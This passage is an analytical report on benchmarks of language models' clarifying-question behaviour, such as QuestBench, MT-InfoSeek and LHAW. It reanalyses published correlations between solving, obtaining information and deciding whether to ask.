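Few logic problems were dropped, because the complete versions have yes/no answers. Someone guessing at random on five versions of a problem would get at least one right 97% of the time. Gemma 2 2B got 50.8% of the complete versions right, about the rate expected from guessing, yet 96% of its problems were kept. GPT-4o got 51.9% right, and all of its problems were kept. A higher solving score on logic than on planning also isn't evidence of better reasoning, since a model can guess a yes/no answer but has to write out a whole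 plan.

The planning comparison removes many problems. The ones a model can solve are probably easier in other ways too, with fewer blocks or shorter plans, and that alone could make the right question easier to find. The set of remaining problems also differs between models. Gemma 2 27B's 30.8% comes from 117 problems and GPT-4o's 33.4% from 2,275, so the similarity between these figures means very little.

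### Finding the right question without being able to solve the problem

Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability may be necessary for asking good questions. The published tables also allow a check on this, because subtracting a model's results on the problems it could solve leaves its score on those it couldn't. The figures below for unsolved problems are this report's own calculations.

When GPT-4o answered directly, it solved 40 of the 151 complete equation problems. It still picked the right question for 107 of the 111 it failed. This makes sense because one can see that Janet's original number of eggs is missing without subtracting anything. GPT-4o solved all 151 problems when it wrote out its reasoning, so it failed the 111 because it had to answer without working through the steps, not because it lacked the ability.

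Gemma 2 27B is a better test because it failed some problems even with chain of thought. It picked the right question on 72% of the word problems it couldn't solve and 82% of those it could. In planning, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking made the right choice on 39% of the problems it couldn't solve and 54% of those it could, though some of these right choices may have been on problems where no question was needed.

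A model doesn't have to solve a problem to find the right question, but it may need some of the reasoning involved in solving it. Both tasks require working out which quantities the answer depends on, but only solving requires calculating the answer. QuestBench doesn't measure the shared reasoning separately, so it can't show whether a model could ask well without it.

### What the correlations add

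To calculate the earlier correlations between solving and asking, Li and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over the versions of a problem and over prompts. They also correlated models' ability to detect that something is missing with their ability to identify it. In the detection test, the model could answer a problem or reply "not sure". The last column below was calculated for this report from the published chain-of-thought scores, treating each of the eight models as one data point.

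| Set | Solving and asking, by model and problem | Detecting and identifying, by model and problem | Solving and asking, across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Planning | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| Equations | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| Word problems | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

All of these are Spearman rank correlations. The figures in the first column pool different models, which can inflate a correlation, as in the earlier example of a weak and a strong model. For planning, the correlation can also be calculated for one model at a time, from the number of problems it solved and its score on them. This report calculates it for the five models outside the Gemma family, with and without chain of thought. The correlation between solving a problem and asking the right question about it ranges from 0.12 to 0.30. That is lower than the pooled 0.40, as expected if differences between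 models account for part of the pooled figure. Some of the gap could also arise because the pooled figure uses averages, which are less noisy than single answers.

Noise can greatly lower the measured correlation between solving problems and asking the right questions about them. Suppose half the problems are easy and half are hard. A model has an 80% chance of solving each easy problem and the same chance of asking the right question about it, while both chances are 40% for each hard problem. Solving and asking are then equally difficult on every problem, yet the expected correlation is only 0.17 with one attempt at each and 0.38 with three. A measured correlation between 0.2 and 0.4 could therefore reflect a much closer relationship. Correcting for this requires knowing how repeatable the scores are.

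The very small p-values that Li and colleagues report make it very unlikely that the true correlation is zero, but they don't show how large the correlation would be without the noise, or how much of it comes from differences between models.

The low correlation between detecting and identifying in planning has a simpler explanation. Without chain of thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "not sure" on 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.7% of the problems, respectively, when that was the right answer for 41.8%. If nearly every detection score is close to zero, the scores can't correlate strongly with anything. Gemini's result is still odd, because it chose correctly on nearly half of the planning problems when given a list of possible questions. The list seems to have helped it a great deal.

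Across models, the relationship looks much stronger. The rank correlations between asking on QuestBench and solving the complete problems are 0.67 to 0.90. These are similar to the median of 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks, even though both scores here come from versions of the same problems.

Eight models are too few to conclude much more. With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and the correlation for logic is lower. The result also depends on the prompt. Without chain of thought, the correlation is 0.36 for logic and −0.04 for planning. These figures exclude Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which reasons before answering regardless of the prompt. The planning figure is mostly due to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was the best of the remaining seven models at solving the complete problems and the worst at asking.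 Without Claude, the planning correlation would be 0.54.

### Why a solvable problem can be hard to ask about

In March 2025, Li and colleagues wrote that the ability to solve complete problems "may not be sufficient" for success on QuestBench. They changed this to "is not sufficient" in the version published at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The planning results support the stronger wording if it refers to solving one complete version of a problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the wrong question on 46% of the planning problems for which it could solve at least one complete version.

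Finding the right question can take more of the same reasoning as solving the problem, so asking doesn't necessarily require a different kind of ability. To see that the position of block d matters, a model has to plan once with d on top of b and once without it. A model that can solve only one of these versions counts as able to solve the problem, but it may be unable to tell that the two plans differ. Keeping only the problems where a model solved every version would have made the comparison fairer.

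The same applies to logic. A model can test a possible question by working out what follows from a "yes" and what follows from a "no". Trying attributes at random takes 6.1 guesses on average, so finding the right one takes about twelve rounds of reasoning, each similar to solving the complete problem once. With chain of thought, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking solved 88.6% of the complete logic problems. At that rate, it would get twelve in a row right about 23% of the time. Its actual asking score was 34.6%. This estimate is crude, since a model can skip unpromising attributes and some mistakes wouldn't matter, but it shows that a large gap between solving and asking can arise without any separate skill.

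Results from newer models make accumulated mistakes a less convincing explanation. For their August 2026 study, Huang and colleagues rebuilt the logic set and told models to choose exactly one attribute to ask about in the problems with one missing fact. They allowed only one correct choice per problem, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. At high reasoning effort, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B solved every complete problem but picked the missing fact only 32.5% of the time. Accumulated mistakes probably don't explain that gap, since the model makes almost no mistakes in solving.

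The model may not have checked enough of the possible questions. At medium effort, it picked the right fact 17.5% of the time. More reasoning nearly doubled that score but raised its accuracy on complete problems only from 97.5% to 100%. The smaller gpt-oss-20B also got better at picking the right fact, improving from 23.5% to 38.5%. These results fit the idea that asking draws on general reasoning, provided the model does enough of it.

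Models also did far better when they could ask again. GPT-5 picked the missing fact 58.5% of the time with a single choice, but when it could ask one question per turn, it found the fact every time, in 2.1 questions on average. Gpt-oss-120B at high effort went from 32.5% to 97.8%, with 2.6 questions. The prompt in this version warned models that they didn't have enough information, so it doesn't test whether they would have noticed. But when these models missed the fact on the first try, they could usually find it by asking more questions. Whether a wrong first question matters depends on how burdensome the question is. For example, a patient wouldn't mind one unnecessary question about a cough, but might mind an unnecessary scan.

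On the original style of equation problem with one fact missing, all six models that Huang and colleagues tested obtained the fact at least 98.5% of the time, including one with only 4 billion parameters. This leaves almost no difference between the models to measure. In a harder version with longer chains of dependence and more irrelevant quantities, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120B still obtained the fact every time, but Qwen3-30B fell to 46%, well below the smaller Qwen3-4B at 81%. Qwen3-30B asked an average of 0.46 questions per problem, so it answered more than half of the problems without asking anything.

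*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) mixes QuestBench's incomplete word problems with complete ones and checks whether a model declines to answer the incomplete ones. "I don't know" counts as a success on those, so a model can do well without knowing which fact is missing.

On the rebuilt logic problems, solving ability doesn't explain most of the differences in how well newer models pick the missing fact. Six of the model and effort combinations that Huang and colleagues tested solved at least 97.5% of the complete problems, but their scores for picking the missing fact ranged from 17.5% to 47%. Model size doesn't explain the differences either. Gpt-oss-20B scored higher than gpt-oss-120B at both effort levels, and Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.5%, compared with 35% for Qwen3.5-35B and 43.5% for Qwen3.5-122B. With 200 problems per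 model, gaps of six or seven points could be due to chance, but a strong effect of size would probably have shown up. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 78%, almost 20 points ahead of GPT-5.

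## Obtaining information compared with using it

Many tests of question-asking score only the model's final answer. A model can be right because it obtained the facts it needed, or because it guessed well without them, so its accuracy has two parts:

accuracy = P(sufficient) × P(correct if sufficient) + P(not sufficient) × P(correct anyway)

P(sufficient) is the probability that the model ends up with enough information to determine the answer.

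Suppose two models both obtain enough information half the time. The first answers correctly 95% of the time when it has enough and 60% when it doesn't, so it scores 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. The second answers correctly 70% and 30% of the time, so it scores 50%. Their scores differ by 27.5 points although they are equally good at obtaining information. Even if the second model always obtained enough, it would score 70%, still below the first.

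General knowledge and reasoning ability probably raise both of the "correct" terms, so final accuracy could correlate with general capability even if every model asked questions equally well.

### Guessing the diagnosis

In MediQ, a model reads a multiple-choice question and some opening information about a patient, and it can ask for more details before answering. Huang and colleagues obtained the earlier figure of roughly 60–70% right without asking by giving Qwen3-30B only the opening information and telling it to pick an option. With the full information, the same model was right 86–91% of the time, depending on the set of cases, so perfect questions would have added only 22 to 28 points.

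One way to correct for this is to measure how much of the gap between a model's score without asking and its score with full information the model closes by asking questions. If the first model in the example above scores 60% without asking and 95% with full information, it closes half the gap by reaching 77.5%. If the second model scores 30% without asking and 70% with full information, it also closes half the gap by reaching 50%. The share of the gap closed equals P(sufficient), as long as a model that fails to obtain enough information does as well as it would have without asking.

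The best system in *MediQ* (2024) closed 51.2% of the gap. But in a simpler version, models that could ask questions without a special method for deciding when to stop did worse than models that had to answer immediately. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) takes this as a sign that seeking information is hard for models. The result also suggests that the correction can fail, because here it would give a negative rate for how often models obtain enough information, which is impossible. The models still had the opening information, so something about the conversation must have made their answers worse.

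The best system rated its own confidence from 1 to 5, explained the rating and combined several samples before deciding whether to ask again. Even with these steps, only models with more than 70 billion parameters beat the version that answered immediately. Final accuracy doesn't show whether the larger models asked better questions or made better use of the replies.

### Measuring sufficiency directly

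MT-InfoSeek, a set of tests published by Huang and colleagues in August 2026, directly measures P(sufficient), the final sufficiency score introduced earlier. Calculating this score requires knowing exactly which facts would settle each problem.

In the paper, a set of facts is sufficient if learning all of them would determine the answer, whatever the facts turn out to be. A minimal sufficient set is a sufficient set of the smallest possible size, and that size, k, measures how much information is missing. In an example adapted from the paper, we know that an animal is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers form a minimal sufficient set, so k is 3. This is the number of facts needed in the worst case, since the asker needs all three if the animal is a turtle but only needs to ask about gills if it is a shark.

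MT-InfoSeek covers five domains:

| Domain | What the model has to find | Problems | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Whether Alice has some attribute, given rules about her | 600 | 1,200 |
| Mathematics | An unknown quantity in a set of equations | 3,480 | 3,480 |
| Biology | How a network of genes settles down, or the final state of one gene | 800 | 2,326 |
| Medicine | A diagnosis or the next step in treating a patient | 370 | 1,595 |
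| General knowledge | The hidden target in Twenty Questions | 1 | 405 |

Tasks outnumber problems because, outside mathematics, the researchers run each possible answer to a problem as a separate task with the same opening information. In logic, for example, Alice is stubborn in one task and not stubborn in the other. A model that always picks the more likely answer gets one task right and the other wrong. Each mathematics problem has only one task and so lacks this control, but a model is unlikely to guess a number correctly.

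The control stops a model from benefiting from a good sense of which answer is likely, but the model can still guess. In 200 tasks from one set of gene problems with four missing facts and two possible answers, Qwen3.5-35B never obtained enough information but still got 48.5% right.

The logic results fit the accuracy formula closely. If a model is always right when it has enough information and guesses between two answers otherwise, its accuracy should be 50% plus half the share of tasks in which it obtained enough information. With three facts missing, GPT-5 obtained enough in 95.5% of tasks, which predicts an accuracy of 97.8%, and it scored 97.3%. Gemini 3 Flash obtained enough in only 40.5%, which predicts 70.3%, and it scored 67.5%. Of the 15 entries (two models appear twice, at different levels of reasoning effort), 14 are within about seven points of the prediction. The exception,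 Qwen3-Next-80B, scored 28.3%, so far below the 50% expected from guessing that it must often have failed to give a usable answer.

In logic, final accuracy is a good guide to which models obtain enough information. The two scores correlate at 0.94 across the 15 entries. Accuracy mainly understates the differences between models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash differ by 55 points on obtaining enough information but by 30 points on accuracy.

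In mathematics, one model did much worse at using information than at obtaining it. When four facts were missing from the simpler equations, gpt-oss-120B at medium effort obtained enough information in 60% of tasks but solved only 32%, so it must have failed at least 47% of the tasks in which it had enough information. Qwen3-4B scored 98% on both measures. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain gpt-oss-120B's result, because it did better on the harder equations, obtaining enough information in 88% of tasks and solving 81%.

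### How much is missing, and which facts

Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could tell how many facts a logic problem was missing before asking any questions. The models almost never said that nothing was missing, but their guesses were often too low. With two facts missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. GPT-5 was right 93.5% of the time when one fact was missing, 50% when two were and 25.5% when three were.

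Models were even worse at naming the whole set of missing facts in advance. When they could choose up to four facts, no model named exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two were missing, or more than 20% when three were missing. Telling them the correct number helped only a little. Most logic problems have several minimal sufficient sets, but the researchers chose one and barred models from asking about the alternatives, so the low scores don't come from marking equally good sets as wrong.

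But as with a single missing fact, some of the same models did very well when they could ask one question at a time, which meant they could learn from each reply and didn't have to foresee everything they would need. When told that three facts were missing, GPT-5 named the right three 16.5% of the time, but it obtained enough information in 95.5% of its conversations, asking 4.7 questions on average.

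Models that were better at estimating the number of missing facts were not better at obtaining them, either. Qwen3-30B was the best at recognizing that three facts were missing, with 40.5% correct, but it obtained enough information in only 27.5% of tasks. GPT-5-mini was correct only 18.5% of the time but obtained enough information in 85.8% of tasks. Across 13 entries, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.39, which is compatible with no relationship.

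### Good questions and enough questions

To see what separates successful models, Huang and colleagues correlated final sufficiency in logic with three features of each model's behavior. They counted a question as correct if it was about a fact in the minimal sufficient set.

| Feature | One fact missing | Three facts missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct questions in turns 1–3 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
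| Number of turns | 0.19 | 0.66 |

The third feature, the share of correct questions from the fourth turn on, had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48. With about 14 entries, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.53 to differ significantly from zero, so the results for late questions are only suggestive.

The researchers conclude that when a lot is missing, it matters more to keep asking useful questions than to start with the right one. But part of the relationship with the number of turns is arithmetic, because a model that asks two questions can't obtain three facts. In the single-gene problems, the correlation reaches 0.97 with four facts missing, but most models asked only roughly one question, so they could hardly have succeeded however well they chose it.

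Final sufficiency depends on how many questions a model asks as well as how good they are. Gemini 3 Flash was the best model at picking a single missing logic fact, but when three were missing, it asked only 2.8 questions on average and usually answered without enough information. GPT-5, by contrast, kept asking after it had enough information in 81.5% of its conversations. Final sufficiency doesn't penalize these extra questions, so a model that asked about everything would get a perfect score if it had enough turns.

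An experiment on stopping separates the two to some extent. The researchers rejected any answer that a model gave before it had asked three questions, but let it choose the questions. Qwen3-30B's final sufficiency rose from 27.5% to 53.2%, while GPT-5-mini's rose only from 85.8% to 88.7%, a rise that could be due to chance. The gap between the two models shrank from 58 points to 36. A good part of the original gap therefore came from Qwen3-30B answering too early, although the rejections also gave it a sign that it didn't know enough yet.

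Models can recover from a bad first question. When the first question missed the needed facts but the second found one, 12 of 14 entries reached a final sufficiency within five points of what they reached after a good first question. But this comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question also missed, so it doesn't show how often models recover.

### Asking in the right order

In the medical problems, the right question depends on earlier replies. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a 35-year-old has pain in an upper limb. The model asks where the pain is worst, and the patient says the hand. It then asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and they don't. It next asks whether any finger clicks or catches when bent, and one does, which points to trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the question about cold fingers would have been useless.

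The researchers took 59 decision trees like this from medical textbooks and guidelines, and hid the last one to four findings on the path to each recommendation. With three findings hidden, GPT-5-mini was right in 82% of conversations when it obtained all three in the right order, and in 62% when it obtained all three in a different order. Each group had about 60 conversations. When it missed a finding, it was right in 53% of conversations if the order was right and 26% if it wasn't.

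The bad order may not be what causes the wrong answers, because a model that knows the decision tree is likely both to ask in the right order and to know what the findings mean. A second experiment supports this explanation. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini all 59 trees to consult, its accuracy in conversations where it obtained every finding rose to 98% when it asked in the right order and 93% when it didn't, so most of the difference disappeared. Only 15 conversations were in the second group.

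Access to the trees also made the models much better at asking. GPT-5-mini obtained all three findings in about 70% of its conversations, up from 33%, and Qwen3-4B did so in 59%, up from 18%. Overall accuracy rose too:

| Model | Without the trees | With the trees |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 55.7% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 38.1% | 71.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.2% | 78.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high effort | 28.1% | 56.5% |

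Qwen3-30B did better than the smaller Qwen3-4B without the trees but worse with them, so the larger model's advantage seems to have come from knowing more medicine. The trees provide more than background knowledge because they specify which question to ask next, but a doctor's knowledge does much the same. On a test like this, knowledge that raises scores on ordinary medical benchmarks also helps a model ask better questions, so separating questions from answers doesn't remove that part of the correlation with general capability.

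### Different models answering from the same dialogue

In Twenty Questions, models word their own questions, so there is no fixed list of facts to obtain. Huang and colleagues instead estimate the share of the remaining uncertainty that each question should remove on average, which is the expected information gain divided by the current entropy. They calculate this share over a pool of possible targets that the player never sees. A human judge who didn't know the scores preferred the higher-scoring question in 76.5% of 200 pairs.

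Better questions generally went with more wins, but two models could ask equally good questions and win at very different rates. In games about common animals, places, food and objects, with a Qwen model answering, the questions from both Qwen3-4B and Gemini 3 Flash would have removed about 17% of the remaining uncertainty on average. Gemini found the target in 46% of its games and Qwen3-4B in 21%. By the end, the replies had narrowed the possibilities by a similar amount for both models, so Gemini's advantage probably came mostly from how it used the replies.

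In a more direct test of this, several models read the same finished dialogues and tried to name the target. Stronger models were right more often. Because every model saw the same questions and replies, the questions can't explain the difference.

Qwen3-4B lost one game by not using information it had already obtained. The replies had established that the target was something like a bear, but the model went back to candidates that didn't fit and guessed wrongly. Other losses came from failing to tell the last few candidates apart, which is partly a failure to ask good questions.

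The shared-dialogue experiment is strong evidence against using wins in Twenty Questions to measure how well a model asks questions. The similar test in AR-Bench gave the same result for situation puzzles but not for number guessing, so how much the model reading the dialogue matters depends on the game. Both tests vary that model and show that stronger models read better, but neither shows that asking is unrelated to general capability. Testing whether stronger models also ask better would require varying the model that asks and keeping the reading model the same.

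### Is obtaining information a distinct ability?

Huang and colleagues conclude that information seeking "dissociates from answer generation". Their reasons are that models that can answer once they have all the facts still differ widely in how often they obtain them, and that different models reach different answers from the same dialogue.

Qwen3-30B and gpt-oss-20B at high effort each solved about 98% of the logic problems when given all the facts. When three facts were missing and the models had to ask questions, Qwen3-30B obtained enough information in 27.5% of tasks and gpt-oss-20B in 81.8%. Being able to solve a problem with all the facts is therefore not enough to make a model good at asking for missing ones.

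However, two measures can differ widely and still be highly correlated. Suppose three models answer 96%, 98% and 100% of complete problems correctly and obtain enough information 30%, 60% and 90% of the time, respectively. The correlation between the two scores is exactly 1, even though the models differ far more in asking than in answering.

The paper's appendix has the figures needed to calculate the actual correlation across ten entries. The rank correlation between accuracy with all the facts and final sufficiency is 0.75 when two facts are missing and 0.77 when three are. That is about the same as the median of 0.73 between pairs of ordinary benchmarks. With only ten entries, the true correlation with three facts missing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. All ten scored over 80% with the full facts, so a harder test of answering might give a different result. Still, these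 figures give no sign that obtaining information correlates less with answering than ordinary benchmarks do with each other.

This answering score covers only logic problems, so it isn't a general capability score. Epoch AI has published scores on its index for six of the models. The table compares them with final sufficiency when three facts are missing, using the gene problems in which the model has to work out how the whole network settles down:

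| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Final sufficiency, logic | Final sufficiency, gene networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 38.0% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 150.7 | 40.5% | 23.8% |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 95.5% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 145.8 | 85.8% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 144.1 | 72.0% | 17.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 140.6 | 90.3% | 34.2% |

The rank correlation with the index is −0.60 for logic and 0.54 for gene networks. With six models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so these results are inconclusive. The index is also imprecise for individual models. GPT-5's plausible range is 147 to 156, which covers half the models in the table. Including more models that have index scores would help, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* notes that the index covers smaller models less consistently because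 Epoch prioritizes frontier models.

The negative figure for logic comes mainly from the two Gemini models, which have the highest capability scores but stopped asking questions early. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked only 3.2 questions on average, so it could rarely waste one and still succeed. It asked about as many in the gene networks (3.1) but chose them well enough to beat every other model, so its low logic score can't reflect a general inability to obtain information.

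If obtaining information is one skill, models that are good at it in logic should also tend to be good at it in gene networks. When three facts are missing, the rank correlation between scores in the two areas is 0.42 across all 15 entries. It is 0.65 without Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the researchers left out of their own comparisons because they tested it in fewer conditions. At 0.65, the two tests of obtaining information correlate about as strongly as ordinary benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, for which the median is 0.68.

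## Deciding whether to ask at all

Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on the logic problems because it stopped asking too early. Some models ask no questions at all, although they could write excellent ones. A test can therefore give very different results depending on whether it scores the quality of a model's questions or how readily the model asks them.

### Good questions that a model rarely asks

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 654 pictures, each with an instruction that looked reasonable but had a hidden problem. The instruction might mention an object that wasn't in the picture, fit several objects equally well, rely on contradictory information, or be impossible to carry out. In one example, a robot has to put away "the computer" when there are several on the desk.

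The models could either ask a clarifying question or answer. A question counted as correct if it was relevant to the hidden problem. In a second version, the prompt required the models to ask a question.

| Model | How often it asked | Questions that were relevant | Overall score, free to ask or answer | Overall score, required to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13.76% | 98.88% | 32.75% | 94.62% |
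| GPT-4o | 52.37% | 97.36% | 58.19% | 96.32% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.13% | 87.89% | 80.25% | 66.87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.25% | 85.03% | 53.36% | 62.90% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 64.06% | 39.40% | 25.24% | 49.71% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-4B | 15.74% | 36.78% | 11.50% | 46.85% |

Of the six models, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 asked the most relevant questions but asked least often. It ranked fourth overall when it could choose whether to ask, and second when it had to ask. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, beat it by 47 points overall because it asked nearly every time. If o3 had asked as often as InternVL and its questions had stayed as relevant, it would have scored about 92%. The same six models could suggest that question-asking rises with general capability or that it doesn't, depending on which measure is used.

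When o3 had to ask about every picture, 95% of its questions were still relevant, so their relevance didn't depend on asking about only the most obvious problems. The prompt that required a question must have made InternVL's questions worse, because it asked a relevant question about 80% of all the pictures when it had a choice and only 67% when it had none. Asking about the remaining pictures can't have lowered that figure, since it is a share of all the pictures.

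There is good evidence that o3 could recognize many of the problems it didn't ask about. When Yan and colleagues asked it directly, for example whether the object was in the picture, it was right 83% of the time. Without that prompt or an invitation to ask, it dealt with the problem only 31% of the time. Every picture has a problem, so the right answer to the direct question is always the same for each type of problem, and a model could do well on some types by habitually giving the same answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right on 96% of the missing objects, where the answer is always "no", and on 3% of the contradictions, where it is always "yes". It seems to have answered "no" almost regardless of the picture. o3 scored 96% and 75% on the same two types, so a habit like that can't explain its results.

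The study's main weakness is that every instruction in it has a problem. A model that always asks is therefore not penalized, so InternVL's 91% could come from noticing problems or from asking regardless of the instruction.

Reasoning models were similarly reluctant to ask questions about incomplete math problems. In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) removed either a necessary fact or the goal from complete problems. One original problem is to convert a bicycle's speed from feet per minute to inches per second. One incomplete version leaves out the speed, and another gives the speed but no question. They tested five models from early 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini.

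The models asked for information in roughly 25% of cases when given only the problem, and in about 50% when the prompt said they could ask. When they did ask, between 85% and 100% of their questions addressed what was missing, according to DeepSeek-R1, the judge model.

The paper suggests that models notice the gap but try to solve the problem anyway. The reasoning available for two of the models gives this some support when a fact was missing. In 19–28% of those failures, the model recognized in its reasoning that it needed to ask, and in one case it drafted a question before giving an answer instead. When the goal was missing, the failures look more like the models didn't notice the gap. They recognized the need to ask in at most 5% of those failures and invented a goal in more than 90%.

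### Telling requests apart and being ready to ask

Whether a model asks depends on how well it can tell incomplete requests from complete ones (its discrimination) and how strong the signs of a gap have to be before it asks (its threshold). Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two.

Suppose model A asks on 90% of incomplete requests and 60% of complete ones, while model B asks on 50% of incomplete requests and 10% of complete ones. On a test with only incomplete requests, A scores 90% and B scores 50%. If half of the requests are complete, B makes the right decision 70% of the time and A 65%.

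The theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence that information is missing. This evidence varies from request to request along a bell curve, and the curve for incomplete requests lies higher than the one for complete requests. The model asks whenever the evidence exceeds its threshold. If the two curves are equally wide, the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, is called d′. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas for d′ and for the position of the threshold, c:

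d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(F))

Here H is the share of incomplete requests on which the model asks a question, and F is the share of complete requests on which it asks one. The function z converts a share into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is 0.25, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asks on incomplete requests (H) | 90% | 50% |
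| Asks on complete requests (F) | 60% | 10% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 0 + 1.28 = 1.28 |
| Threshold (c) | −0.77 | 0.64 |

B distinguishes incomplete requests from complete ones better than A does, although it asks much less often. Its positive c means it is biased toward not asking. If B's threshold for asking were lowered until it asked on 90% of incomplete requests, it would ask on 50% of complete ones, compared with A's 60%.

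That conclusion depends on the two curves being equally wide, in which case z(H) and z(F) rise by the same amount as the threshold falls. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that the widths usually differ when language models answer factual questions, with z(H) rising only 0.52 to 0.84 times as fast as z(F). At a ratio of about 0.835, A and B would discriminate equally well and differ only in their thresholds. One pair of percentages per model isn't enough to tell whether this is the case. Researchers would have to measure each model at several thresholds, for example by giving it instructions that encourage or discourage asking.

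A game with colours shows the difference between readiness and discrimination in real models. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026), models saw three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them, such as "Middle square is dark purple." They had to pick the right grid or, if uncertain, ask for clarification. Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked for clarification on 24% of the descriptions and GPT-5-mini on 13%.

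GPT-5-mini asked more often when the grids looked alike (17%) than when they were easy to tell apart (6%), while Qwen asked nearly as often in both cases (24% and 26%). Ali and colleagues also ran the game without the option to ask, which roughly shows when a question was needed. From their figures, GPT-5-mini asked about roughly 42% of the descriptions it had got wrong in that run and 10% of those it had got right, for a d′ of about 1.1. Qwen's rates were 23% and 24%, for a d′ close to zero. On the full set of games, Qwen did slightly better, at about 31% and 21%.

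One of the researchers judged only 42% of Qwen's questions relevant to the task, and Qwen's accuracy on the descriptions it asked about fell slightly after a person replied. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B almost never asked, although it picked the wrong grid nearly half the time. GPT-5-mini's clarification rate was between those of the two Qwen models, but only GPT-5-mini clearly asked when it needed to.

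### When complete questions aren't complete

The mathematics study also gave models the original problems, so we can calculate d′ from its results. For problems with a missing fact in the harder of its two collections, telling models that they could ask produced a large drop in the threshold c, from an average of 1.28 to 0.79, but also raised d′ from 1.17 to 1.50. The models asked about many more of the incomplete problems and only a few more of the complete ones.

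Permission to ask may have improved the models' discrimination by leading them to check whether something was missing. But some of the supposedly complete problems may also have had gaps. Models asked questions on 2–4% of them even without permission. If some of those questions were justified, the real rate of unnecessary questions was lower than measured, and the rise in d′ could be partly or wholly an illusion.

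*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, November 2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions, each with and without the name or thing it was about. For example, a question about Geronimo's tribe became one about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification, or occasionally refused, on between 31.7% and 35.9% of the underspecified versions, but on only 1.7% (twelve cases) of the complete ones. Nine of those twelve were multiple-choice questions whose options the researchers hadn't shown, so not answering was reasonable.

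The models range from 27 billion to 120 billion parameters, but their clarification rates differ by only about four percentage points. With 142 questions per model, that gap could easily be due to chance, so there is almost no variation to correlate with general capability. The prompt's instruction to answer accurately and concisely may have kept the rates down.

In the first round of scoring, two people marked the responses and agreed on most of them, but they generally treated a request for clarification as a wrong answer. Sadi and colleagues checked the labels and reclassified 247 responses, 238 of them to underspecified questions. Only 239 responses to underspecified questions ended up as clarifications or refusals, so the original labels would have given a clarification rate of almost zero.

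### What moves the threshold

The sensible threshold depends on what a question costs. Let p be the probability that answering immediately leads to a mistake, L the cost of that mistake, and q the cost of asking. If the user's reply would prevent the mistake, asking is worthwhile when

p × L > q, or equivalently p > q / L.

Suppose a mistake about the paint means another trip to the shop, which takes the user an hour. If a question takes a minute, the model should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 2%. If the user is in a meeting and an interruption takes up a quarter of an hour, the model should ask only when the chance is above 25%. The model's estimate of that chance might be the same in both cases, so its clarification rate can fall a long way without any loss of ability.

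*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 tasks with information removed, running each three times. When the prompt said that the user was present and waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions. When the prompt described a busy executive who should be interrupted only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124. Asking improved its average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. Each of the additional 142 questions therefore added about half as much progress as each of the first 124, as expected if the model mostly dropped the less useful ones.

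Models given the same instructions also differ a lot in how often they ask. Pu and colleagues removed information from three sets of long tasks, covering office work, software repair and the use of online tools, and gave the models a simulated user to consult. GPT-5.2 asked in 81–97% of its attempts, depending on the set. Gemini 3 Pro asked in 12–63% and Gemini 3 Flash in 0–50%.

According to a judge model, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which it asked anything, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini 3 Flash missed necessary questions in 31% of such attempts and Gemini 3 Pro in 27%. These two figures understate how often the Gemini models failed to ask, because they exclude attempts in which the models asked nothing. GPT-5.2 asked a lot of questions but still missed necessary ones in 21% of its attempts.

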